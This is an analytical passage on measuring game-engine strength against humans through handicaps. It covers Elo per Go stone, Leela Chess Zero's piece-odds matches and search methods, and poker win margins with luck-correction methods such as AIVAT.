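To compare handicaps with ratings, we need to know how many Elo points a handicap stone is worth. That number depends on how well the players play. A common argument is that a point on the board is worth more Elo the closer both players are to perfect play.

Suppose each player loses some points through mistakes during a game. The final margin is the head start plus the difference between the two players' losses, which varies from game to game. Let the typical variation, the standard deviation, be *s* points, and assume it follows the normal distribution. A player with an advantage of six points then wins with the following frequency:

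| Variation in the margin (*s*) | Chance of winning | Elo equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 58% | 56 |
| 15 points | 66% | 112 |
| 6 points | 84% | 290 |
| 3 points | 98% | 653 |

The same six points are worth more than eleven times as much Elo in the bottom row as in the top one, because a six-point lead between weak players disappears with the first big mistake but almost always survives between two nearly perfect players. If neither player made any mistakes, an advantage of half a point would win every game, so its Elo value would be infinite.

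Any player is a finite number of points away from perfect play, but the Elo value of each point can grow without limit as players approach perfect play. Two engines that differ in skill by one point per game could be hundreds of Elo apart. An engine's rating could therefore keep rising steeply while the handicap it can give hardly changes, and both measures would be correct.

Ratings of ordinary players support the argument. The European Go Federation gives players 100 rating points per rank, and one rank should correspond to one handicap stone. Since 2021 it has calculated the expected score of a player rated *a* against one rated *b* as

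expected score = 1/(1 + ((3300 − *a*)/(3300 − *b*))^7)

The federation chose the constants to fit results from European tournaments. The odds of winning depend on how far each player's rating is below 3300, and halving a player's distance from 3300 multiplies that player's odds by 2^7, or 128. The table shows how many ordinary Elo points one rank is worth at several levels.

| Weaker player | Rating | Stronger player's expected score | Elo per stone |
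|---|---|---|---|
| near-beginner (20 kyu) | 100 | 56% | 39 |
| improving amateur (10 kyu) | 1100 | 58% | 57 |
| strong amateur (1 dan) | 2100 | 65% | 106 |
| top amateur (7 dan) | 2700 | 78% | 222 |
| top professional (9 dan) | 2940 | 91% | 396 |

A stone's value rises almost sixfold from near-beginners to top amateurs. The last row is less reliable, because few top professionals play in European tournaments and the formula has a ceiling at 3300, where the expected score becomes 1. Smaller variation explains only part of the rise. A stone is worth 13 points only to someone who can use it well, and beginners waste much of its value.

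Results from programs imply even more Elo per stone. DeepMind's 2016 paper put AlphaGo almost 1,000 Elo above Crazy Stone in even games. AlphaGo won 77% of games when it gave Crazy Stone four stones, which corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo. The handicap therefore removed about 750 points, or about 215 for each of the three and a half full stones. DeepMind rated the version that beat Ke Jie about 1,120 points above the one that beat Lee Sedol and put the difference at three stones, or about 450 Elo per full stone. Both the rating gap and the three-stone estimate come from self-play, and the estimate is rounded, so it could easily be off by half a stone.

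At the start of the Shin match, an engine gave the player with 18.5 extra points a 99% chance of winning. Such estimates assume that both sides play about as well as the engine. A 99% chance corresponds to an advantage of about 800 Elo, which makes each point worth about 43 Elo and each stone about 560, compared with about 8 Elo per point for a European 1 dan. Evidence from both humans and programs therefore suggests that a stone is worth roughly 40 Elo near the bottom of the scale and 500 or more near the top.

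The argument's weakest assumption is that mistakes shrink smoothly. In Go, one misread fight can lose a group of stones worth 30 points, and even strong players occasionally make such mistakes. If rare disasters decide most games at the top, a small lead offers less protection than the normal curve implies. Shin, for example, lost his first game from a position where the engine gave him a 99% chance of winning. That figure was right for KataGo playing itself but not for a human playing KataGo, because the human's errors are larger and account for most of the variation.

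The human end of the scale is the better guide to the gap between KataGo and Shin. If he breaks even at two stones, and a full stone between players like these is worth between 220 and 450 Elo, KataGo leads him by about 330 to 670 points. He would score between 2% and 13% in games without a handicap, and professionals would probably consider even 2% too high. Both ends of that Elo range are far below the lead of about 1,500 points that AlphaGo Zero's rating implied over Ke Jie. At the same rates, 1,500 points would be worth between three and seven full stones. No engine has shown a gap close to seven full stones in official play, which is another reason to treat ratings from self-play as inflated.

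### Playing well when far behind

A handicap match measures the gap in strength only if the engine plays handicap games properly, and engines trained purely to win have trouble doing so. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its estimated probability of winning. This works well in a close game, where a better move clearly raises the estimate. When the engine is far behind, every move may have an estimate close to 1%. A solid move that keeps the deficit at 18 points and a careless one that increases it to 23 then get almost the same estimate, so the engine's choice between them depends on small errors in the estimates.

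AlphaGo showed the problem in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, the only one it lost to him. After Lee found an unexpected move and AlphaGo's estimated chances of winning fell sharply, it played a series of moves that lost points to make threats any professional would answer. Such an engine also gives points away when it is ahead, so few people took AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie in their first game in 2017 as a sign that the players were nearly equal.

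Training data add to the difficulty, because a program that learns from even games with a fixed komi sees few positions in which one side is 20 points ahead after two moves. AlphaGo Zero and similar programs learned only with a komi of 7.5, so their networks had no direct way to judge a game with a different komi.

SAI, a Go program by Francesco Morandin and colleagues, addresses this by estimating a whole curve instead of a single probability. If the program receives *x* bonus points, its estimated chance of winning is

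chance = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*α* + *x*)))

The network estimates *α* and *β* for each position. *α* is the program's lead in points, so a bonus of −*α* would make the game even. *β* is how sharply the chance of winning changes with each extra point. It converts directly to ratings, with each point worth about 174*β* Elo. At the start of Shin's games, a 99% chance of winning with an 18.5-point lead implies a *β* of about 0.25. Near the end of a game, when few mistakes remain possible, *β* should be much higher.

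SAI can use the curve to choose moves in lopsided games. When it is far ahead, it can subtract imaginary points from its score and average its winning chances over a range of such scores. A move that gives up five points then looks worse, because it would lose some of the closer games in that range. When SAI is behind, imaginary bonus points raise its estimated winning chances from near zero to a level at which it can distinguish better moves from worse ones. Morandin and colleagues showed on a small nine-by-nine board that this method made the program win by more and let it play with handicaps.

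David Wu, who created KataGo, made it use the score in both training and search. The network predicts the winner, the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Predicting the score and ownership also speeds up learning, because each game gives hundreds of facts to learn from instead of one win or loss. Komi is one of the network's inputs, and it varies between training games, with very unusual values in a small share of them. During search, KataGo mostly maximises its chance of winning but adds a smaller reward for points. The reward levels off for large margins, so that the program does not risk a won game to win by 60 points instead of 50.

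These changes keep KataGo playing sensible moves when it is behind, but those moves are not necessarily the most likely to beat a human. A player who starts 18.5 points behind has to get the opponent to make mistakes. The move that loses the fewest points against perfect replies may be easy to answer, while one that loses half a point more could be a move that even Shin would often answer incorrectly.

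KataGo has a partial remedy for this too. Wu trained it on some games in which one side could search many more positions than the other, and gave the network the size of that advantage as an input. An operator can use this input to make KataGo play as if its opponent searched less, which makes it take more risks. But this simulated opponent is still a weaker version of KataGo, and makes different mistakes from a human. In chess, programmers have trained networks specifically for piece odds. A Go engine trained on the errors of professionals might give larger handicaps than KataGo can without being any closer to perfect play.

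Shin took advantage of this limit by giving up possible gains for simple positions. 羊城晚报 argues that humans have little choice, because when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, its opponent has to assume it has already found an answer. An engine built to exploit humans would have tried harder to avoid the 53-move corner sequence in the second game, even if that meant losing a point or two. Two stones may therefore measure how well KataGo turns its greater strength into points against a cautious human, and the full gap could be larger.

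### The three-stone saying

Long before engines were strong, Go professionals liked to guess how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect opponent, often called the god of Go. The usual answer is three for a top player, and in some versions four if the player's life were at stake. Different accounts credit different twentieth-century Japanese champions, and it is unclear who said it first. Fujisawa Hideyuki, a leading player of that period, was humbler about his knowledge, saying that if the god of Go knew a hundred, he himself knew about six. The two estimates are compatible because a player may understand only a small part of the game and still choose moves that lose very little.

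By the formula above, three stones are worth about 32 points. If a two-stone handicap, worth 19 points, is break-even between Shin and KataGo, the saying implies that KataGo is about one stone, or 13 points, short of perfect play. That is possible, but games between engines cannot confirm it. Two copies of KataGo share the same misunderstandings, so their mistakes tend to cancel out and go unpunished. Successful attacks on KataGo show that it still makes some enormous mistakes, though the positions that cause them may seldom arise in ordinary games.

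The record gives clearer evidence for the lower bound. A perfect player who could also exploit the opponent would do at least as well as KataGo, since it could copy KataGo's moves. The break-even handicap against such a player must therefore be at least as large as the one against KataGo, so an estimate of one stone looks too low for any human. The match is also some evidence against a three-stone gap between Shin and KataGo. If three stones were break-even for them, and the third stone were worth 220 to 400 Elo, Shin would win 22% to 9% of games at two stones, and his chance of winning at least two out of three would be about 12% to 2%.

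The handicap a god could give also depends on what counts as perfect play. In a lost chess position every move is equally perfect, but a Go player can still minimise the number of points lost. A god who only did this would choose the best score against perfect replies and set no traps. A god who knew the human opponent's habits could give a larger handicap. It is unclear which kind of god the saying refers to, and the difference could well be one stone.

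The professionals who made the estimate were also weaker than Shin. Modern players have learned openings and judgement from engines. If that has made the best of them half a stone or a stone stronger, a three-stone gap for Shin would mean a gap of three and a half or four for the champions of the 1980s. On the present evidence, three stones is a reasonable guess for today's best player against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and probably slightly too few against one who also exploits human weaknesses. If an engine regularly beat Shin at three stones over a long match, with hours for him to think in each game, that would show the old estimate was too low.

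## Chess games with pieces removed

The handicap engines can give strong chess players grew slowly until 2023 and quickly after that. In March 2008 Rybka, then the leading engine, drew a match 4–4 with the grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili after giving him a pawn and the first move in every game. In November 2025 Leela Chess Zero started without a rook against 17 strong players in Jerusalem, who had 90 minutes each, and scored 22 points out of 31. Engines' ordinary ratings rose more slowly in the last few years of this period than before, so playing strength alone is unlikely to explain the faster growth in handicaps.

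Grandmaster is the highest title in chess and normally requires a FIDE rating of 2500. The next two titles, International Master and FIDE Master, require 2400 and 2300.

### From a pawn to almost a knight

Rybka's first matches were at small odds. In 2007 it beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest while starting each game a pawn down. In January 2008 it beat Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, under a rule that counted every draw as a win for Benjamin. But that June it lost all four knight-odds games to John Meyer, a FIDE Master. A month later it gave Meyer a pawn and three opening moves in a row, and won 3–1.

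Komodo, the engine Larry Kaufman co-wrote, overcame slightly larger handicaps. In 2015 it beat strong grandmasters without losing a game when it played without a pawn, or without a rook while they played without a knight. In 2020 it played without a knight (knight odds) against the grandmaster David Smerdon, who lost the first game and won the other five. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Komodo Dragon, a later version, scored 33% across three knight-odds matches with grandmasters, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Between 2006 and 2020 the top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 650 points, while the handicap that engines could overcome against grandmasters grew from a pawn to not quite a knight.

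### How Leela plays a piece down

Most engines plan for the opponent's strongest reply, which is a poor guide in a lost position. In one well-known example, Black is in check and has only two legal options: block with a rook, which White takes, or move the king to a square that allows a forced checkmate starting with a queen sacrifice. Kaissa, a Soviet program of the 1970s, gave up the rook. Komodo Dragon makes the same choice, according to a test that Uri Blass describes in the thread begun by Kaufman (2024), *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

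Brunetti (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, asked why allowing checkmate was better than losing a rook. Kaufman replied that White is certain to take the rook, but even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice that leads to mate. Both moves lose against perfect play, but allowing checkmate has perhaps a 1% chance of saving the game, compared with 0.001% for losing the rook. That difference is irrelevant to an engine like Stockfish.

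The Leela team's first remedy was a setting called contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as if it were much stronger than its opponent. It then rates tense positions higher, because a weaker player is more likely to go wrong in them, and quiet exchanges lower. In November 2023 the team put a knight-odds bot with this setting on Lichess, a free chess website. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a contempt value of 450, roughly the rating advantage Leela assumed. After almost three months and 1,800 games, the team estimated that the bot, a knight down, played like a human with a FIDE rating of 2630 in rapid chess (five minutes or more per side) and 2700 in blitz.

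Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network played as if its missing bishops were still on the board, and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence caused. So volunteers trained new networks for odds games. They had Leela play a piece down against networks that imitate human players, without ever switching colours. The new networks learned how to play at odds from Leela's moves and how humans reply from its opponents' moves.

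Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. That is few for self-play, and it was enough because training began from a network that already played very well.

The third change was to the search. Leela explores continuations by visiting one new position at a time, and it sends more visits to the moves that have done best so far for whichever side is to move. The longer it searches, the more of its visits go to the opponent's best reply, and the worse any trap looks. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a simple fix. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, Leela freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. It then picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, even if one turns out to be much stronger than the others.

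Suppose Leela has a solid move that will score 10% whatever the opponent does. It also has a trap that will score 5% if the opponent finds the one correct reply, and 60% otherwise. If the correct reply has a share *p* of the visits, Leela values the trap at

value = 5*p* + 60(1 − *p*)

With *p* frozen at 0.3, the trap is worth 43.5% and Leela plays it. In an ordinary search, *p* rises towards 1, the value falls towards 5%, and Leela chooses the solid move. Against a real opponent, the trap is better if the opponent finds the reply less than about 91% of the time.

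Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, Leela's results got worse when it looked further ahead, so the team had limited the bots to about 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. At 800 positions, the new search added about 160 Elo in Joshi's test, close to the 150 Elo that the bots gained against humans online after adopting it in February 2025.

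Freezing the replies can also make Leela blunder, because it underestimates good defences. Kolby McGowan, who has trained several of the networks, explains in the *One million games* thread that Leela now divides its visits between an ordinary search and the frozen one. The search still eventually finds the flaws in Leela's traps, and Leela then stops setting them.

### Knight odds against grandmasters

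The table gives the main results since 2024. Times are for the human player, in minutes for the whole game plus seconds added per move. Leela usually moved within a second or two.

| Date | Opponent | Missing piece | Human's time | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 3+1 to 5+3 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 20.5–3.5 |
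| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 3+2 to 10+5 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

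Navara, a Czech grandmaster rated 2688, faced the first version of the bot, which had contempt but no odds network. He prepared by playing through more than 250 of its games. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, lists the five rules Navara set himself: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. Navara won the first two games so easily that he cut his own time to make the match closer. He lost two of the faster games, one of them because he ran out of time.

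Published scores for the Lenderman match differ. Marcogio9 reports 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses for Leela in 18 games, a score of 83%. Kaufman later counted 19 wins, 3 draws and 2 losses in 24 games, a score of 85%. Kaufman's count most likely includes the same 18 games plus six more, of which Leela won five and drew one.

Liang's match is unusually easy to compare with Navara's, because Liang was rated 2687, one point lower, and also took knight odds, but he faced the odds network. In games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. These scores correspond to Leela playing about 190 Elo below a player of this level against Navara and about 240 above against Liang, a gain of 430 points in under nine months. With so few games, the true gain could easily be a couple of hundred points higher or lower, but Komodo Dragon's 33% against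 grandmasters and Leela's 85% against Lenderman are also about 430 Elo apart.

In January 2025 Benjamin, then 60 and rated 2473, played the first knight-odds match between an engine and a grandmaster with an hour or more per side. Leela was initially limited to 20,000 positions a move (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). After Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third, the team raised the limit to 30,000. Leela then won one game and drew four, the last from a losing endgame. The final score was two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws, according to Kaufman in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

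The very best players have done much worse at blitz. Caruana, then second in the world rankings, scored half a point in nine games. According to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025), members of the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, without a win, before Nakamura played. Nakamura planned to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. He finished with one win, two draws and 13 losses.

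Nakamura expected rook odds to help him much more than knight odds had. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost the rook-odds match too, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. His scores in the two blitz matches, at knight odds and rook odds, differ by about 210 Elo. But he had the first move in eight of the fourteen rook-odds games, and the first move is worth about 100 Elo in odds chess by Leela Chess Zero's estimate. Adjusting for this leaves about 150 Elo for the difference between a knight and a rook. Before the rook-odds match, he had also drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each side has about a minute.

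### Rook odds with 90 minutes to think

The Jerusalem event on 29 November 2025 tested rook odds in near-tournament conditions. Nineteen players met at a chess club and played mostly on real boards, entering their moves online. Wins and draws earned prize money, so players had a reason to try hard, and the organisers could watch for cheating. Leela ran on two home computers and played up to 12 blitz games at once on one of them.

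Seventeen of the players took rook odds, in 31 games. They ranged from about 1900 to 2463, and 12 of them were between 12 and 23 years old. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives these results:

| Opponents | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at rook odds | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players only | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

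A player's performance rating is the rating at which their expected score would equal their actual score. The field averaged 2166, and Leela's 71% score corresponds to a rating 155 points higher. With 31 games, the 95% confidence interval for its performance rating runs from about 2220 to 2460.

The rating also depended on the opponents. Against the untitled players, whose average rating works out to about 2020, Leela's performance rating was only about 2210, about 200 points lower than against the titled ones. Kaufman's explanation is that Leela plays as if its opponent is good enough to score 50% at the odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. Many of the young players were probably also underrated.

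Players could lose a rook's advantage without making gross blunders. Kaufman checked the games with Lichess's accuracy score, a percentage that falls whenever a move worsens Stockfish's evaluation. No human player won with less than 97%, while some drew with 94% and some lost with more than 90%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then won after the opponent made further small errors. The five human winners simplified into endgames where the extra material decided the game.

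Seven other games were at different odds. Leela won both games in which it started without a knight, one of them against the top-rated player, an international master. When it started without either knight, it won one game, drew three and lost one, although one of the draws followed a computer crash.

From these results, Kaufman estimated that in classical chess a rook handicap would be fair for a human rated about 2400, and a knight handicap for one rated about 2600. He thinks two knights would be fair for an established adult player rated about 2000. The rook estimate fits the results against titled players. There is less evidence for the knight estimate, which relies on one game in Jerusalem and the Benjamin match. Leela's performance rating in that match was about 2430. Adding the 150 points it later gained online from the new search gives 2580, close to Kaufman's figure, but most of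 those online games were much faster.

### A queen for a knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games played within 16 hours. Leela started each game without its queen, and the opponent started without a knight. At three minutes a game without added time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and more than 400 further games followed.

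Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong, an American grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, beat Leela 20 to 14 overall after losing on the first day. The international master Felix Xie had the next best score, losing 25 to 32, and nobody else came close to an even score. At the slower setting, Leela performed at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames where they were still a piece ahead.

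A second challenge began on 21 March, with Leela giving up both knights. The prize was for the first player to achieve a winning score with at least ten wins, at three minutes a game with no added time. Kaufman considered two knights a slightly larger handicap than a queen for a knight, but the bot has a network trained for playing without both knights. He expected only someone of about Xiong's strength to win. Shortly before the start, the international master Kacper Drozdowski had beaten the bot convincingly in test games with an extra second per move.

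### What moves the break-even point

Thinking time has a large effect. Benjamin had practised against the knight-odds bot at ten minutes plus three seconds per move, winning 1 game, drawing 14 and losing 62, a score of about 10%. With roughly seven times as long to think, he scored 56%, a difference of about 420 Elo. Liang scored 2.5 out of 4 in his slower games and 2 out of 10 in his faster ones. A human who is a piece ahead mainly needs time to check for anything they have missed, and Leela gains much less from extra time.

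Kaufman estimates the gap between blitz and classical at about 600 Elo at rook odds. In blitz games against members of the world's top 50, who averaged 2714, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Its performance rating was 2909, which is 588 points above its 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. Because the gap is usually estimated at about 500, Kaufman concludes that odds make thinking time more valuable. But the blitz opponents were also much stronger, and Leela's performance rating rises with the strength of its opponents. Compared with its 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem, the gap is 492, close to the usual estimate.

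If we subtract 500 to 600 points from Leela's blitz result when it gave a queen for a knight, the fair opponent in classical chess would be rated about 2000. In the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, raises the stronger objection that blitz proves little because players overlook simple things at that speed. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster at blitz plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour. He added that longer games are harder to organise because titled players want more money for them and amateurs have more opportunity to cheat unnoticed.

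Like a stone in Go, a chess piece is worth more Elo between strong players than between weak ones. Benjamin's practice results show what different handicaps were worth to one grandmaster at ten minutes plus three seconds. They come from Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*:

| Leela's handicap | Benjamin's score | Elo relative to Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 94% | +478 |
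| Rook, Benjamin moves first | 43% | −49 |
| Rook | 28% | −164 |
| Knight | 10% | −374 |

Raising the odds from a knight to a rook was worth 210 Elo to Benjamin, and raising them from a rook to a queen was worth about 640. Leela Chess Zero's guide for the general public counts a knight as 3 points, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9, with each point worth about 70 Elo. That would make the two steps worth about 110 and 310 Elo. Material was therefore worth about twice as much to Benjamin, a grandmaster playing rapid chess, as in the guide's figures for online players in general. The comparison is rough, because different networks played the different odds and some of the networks changed during his practice.

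The Elo value of a knight also varies in Kaufman's classical estimates, so we can't use a single value to convert every odds result into a rating. If Leela without a handicap would be rated about 3500 on the human scale, giving one knight cancels a lead of 900 points, and giving a second cancels only another 600.

Results also depend on how well the human knows the bot. Navara had played 250 games, Benjamin had played hundreds, and Xiong credited his practice at queen odds. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess player describes a more specialised method that relies on an opening line about 250 years old. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, likes to block the position completely and shuffle his king back and forth. He drew his first three games at rook odds this way, but scored only 2.5 out of 14 overall. By May 2025 he had played more than 3,400 games against the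 queen-odds bot and had the same rating on its leaderboard as Kaufman, a grandmaster.

Leela's side adapts as well. Kaufman regularly updates the opening repertoire to remove lines that have gone badly, so the bots improve even when the network stays the same.

Prizes change what players try to do. In Jerusalem a draw earned money, so accepting a repetition made sense. In the queen-for-knight challenge players needed more wins than losses, so the draws that Leela readily allowed did not help them. That contest ended when one player succeeded, after many others had tried. Xiong's 59% over 34 games is compatible with him and the bot being about evenly matched at that handicap, so his win doesn't show that he would usually beat it.

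### Better chess or more human mistakes?

Kaufman has admitted more than once that he underestimated how far odds play could go. In March 2025 he wrote that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were". He recalled that a decade earlier the best engine could barely give knight odds in classical chess to players rated 2100. Giving a knight to grandmasters seemed impossible, and people would have taken queen odds against strong players as a joke. By December 2025 a player needed to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against an engine giving queen odds. Kaufman concluded that chess is more complicated than he and others had thought.

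By his figures, the rating of a fair opponent at knight odds in classical chess rose from about 2100 to 2600 in ten years. Changes made specifically for odds games could account for the whole rise. The comparison between Navara and Liang suggests that the odds network added about 430 Elo, and Joshi's search added about 150. Both figures come mostly from fast games, but neither change was meant to make Leela stronger in normal chess, and better hardware doesn't explain the gain, since Navara had faced a machine with four graphics cards. Joshi's table is even clearer evidence, because looking at 25 times as many positions cut the bots' score from 35% to 25%, which should not have happened if they lacked ordinary playing strength.

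Some of the improvement came from setting traps for humans, but some came from knowledge about unequal positions that would be useful against any fallible player. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, another forum member suggested that the bot's avoidance of exchanges would work poorly against engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that the weaker side should avoid even exchanges whoever the opponent is, because a side with 8 points of material against 9 is better off than one with 4 against 5. The odds networks also play sensible openings when missing a knight or a bishop, in positions that ordinary networks had seldom encountered.

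We could separate the two effects by having ordinary Leela and an odds bot each give a knight to two equally strong opponents, a network that imitates humans and a conventional engine limited to the same level. If the odds bot outperformed ordinary Leela by the same amount against both, it would just be better at playing a piece down. Any additional gain against the imitator would come from predicting human mistakes. Kaufman says the odds bots do far better than normal engines against human-like programs, and that their advantage is probably smaller but still clear against conventional engines. He gives no figures, but his account implies both kinds of improvement matter.

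Ordinary playing strength matters most once Leela has won its material back. The team now lets the bots search more positions when they are no longer losing, because finding the objectively best move then helps again. Bigger networks have helped too. In tests against other programs in December 2025, a larger one added about 50 Elo at queen odds. Kaufman reports in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that a new network for games with several missing pieces gained about 100 Elo in summer 2025.

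At rook odds, however, no new network had beaten the one from late 2024 a year later, and the gains came from the search. Kaufman expects the odds bots to keep improving much faster than engines do in normal chess, so it is risky to treat today's break-even handicap as a limit. It is even riskier to infer a limit from games in which Stockfish gives odds to an amateur, because Stockfish doesn't try to play for human mistakes.

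## Margins in poker, backgammon and video games

In January 2017 four of the best poker professionals played 120,000 hands against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and finished $1,766,250 behind in chips. Libratus still lost many of the hands, because the cards are random and each side can see only its own. Even a perfect player would lose some hands, so the margin of victory can keep growing after a chess score would have reached its limit of 100–0. But because of luck, it can take tens of thousands of hands to measure that margin.

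### Winnings per hand in poker

Libratus played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Each of the two players holds two private cards, up to five shared cards appear in stages, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand, one player must put in a fixed sum, the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand (*DeepStack*, 2017). A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb on half the hands and 500 on the other half, an average of 750. Strong professionals win about 50 mbb per hand, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

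The final lead reported in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* works out at $14.72 a hand, or 147 mbb with a big blind of $100. Brown et al. (2018) give a p-value of 0.0002, so a program with no edge would do this well in about two of 10,000 such matches. That implies a standard error of about 40 mbb and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70 to 225 mbb, so even 20 days of play narrowed the margin only to within a factor of about three.

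Claudico, an earlier program from the same university, lost to four professionals in 2015 by 92 mbb a hand over 80,000 hands (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*). According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the result was of borderline statistical significance.

| Year | Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
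|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Claudico | four professionals, one at a time | 80,000 | −92 | about 50 |
| 2017 | Libratus | four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | +147 | about 40 |
| 2019 | Pluribus | five professionals at once | 10,000 | +48 | 25 |
| 2019 | Pluribus, five copies | one professional at a time | 10,000 | +32 | 15 |
| 2020 | ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | +165 | 69 |

Claudico's standard error is an estimate that assumes its results varied as much from hand to hand as Libratus's did. The swing of about 240 mbb between the two matches, which were less than two years apart, is large. Kim and Jason Les played in both.

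Progress after 2017 is harder to see. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) describes ReBeL's match with Kim, who had lost the least of the four to Libratus. ReBeL's margin was 18 mbb higher than Libratus's, but that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

Pluribus played the six-player game, where the blinds come round less often and a player who always folds loses only 250 mbb a hand. Its margin of 48 mbb is 19% of that loss. Libratus's 147 mbb is 20% of the 750 mbb lost by always folding in the two-player game, so the two margins are similar by this measure. Brown and Sandholm report p-values of 0.028 and 0.014 for Pluribus's two experiments in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Either result alone could be luck, but a program that only broke even would produce combined evidence this strong only about once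 in 500 attempts.

### Taking luck out of the results

Pluribus lost chips to the five professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, list its raw result as −70 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) a hand, with a standard error of 88. The published figure of +48 comes from AIVAT, a method that estimates each player's luck and subtracts it.

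Suppose a player bets everything with an 80% chance of winning 100 big blinds and a 20% chance of losing 100. The bet wins 60 big blinds on average, so a win includes 40 big blinds of good luck and a loss includes 160 of bad luck. Removing the luck gives +60 either way. AIVAT makes this correction whenever a card appears. It also uses the program's known strategy to average over the other private hands that the program might have played the same way.

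*AIVAT* (2016) reports that the method cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth of the hands are enough for the same precision. For Pluribus it reduced the standard error from 88 to 25, a reduction that would otherwise have taken about twelve times as many hands. The raw loss of 70 doesn't contradict the corrected win of 48, because the two results are only 1.3 raw standard errors apart.

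The correction needs estimates of what each situation is worth. These can be inaccurate without biasing the result, but only if researchers fix them before seeing the hands. To show why this matters, Kim and Sandholm fitted the estimates to the same Pluribus hands they were evaluating. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb a hand, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. With other fitted estimates, they could "prove" that any given player had won or lost.

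Kim and Sandholm consider the original Pluribus analysis correct, but outsiders can't repeat it because they don't have the program's strategy. When they corrected only for the luck of the cards, Kim and Sandholm's best estimate was −22 mbb with a standard error of 75, which is too uncertain to show who was better.

### Exploitability and Cepheus

A margin against professionals does not show how close a program is to perfect play. In a two-player game with hidden information, perfect play means a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the players take turns in each seat. Such a strategy usually involves chance. In rock-paper-scissors, it picks each option at random a third of the time. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to the opponent that best counters it than a perfect strategy would. The random strategy has an exploitability of zero,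 while a player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who always picks paper.

In 2015 Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, achieved an exploitability very close to zero, 0.986 mbb a hand, in heads-up limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* how they trained it on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. The program played against itself and shifted towards the actions that would have done better.

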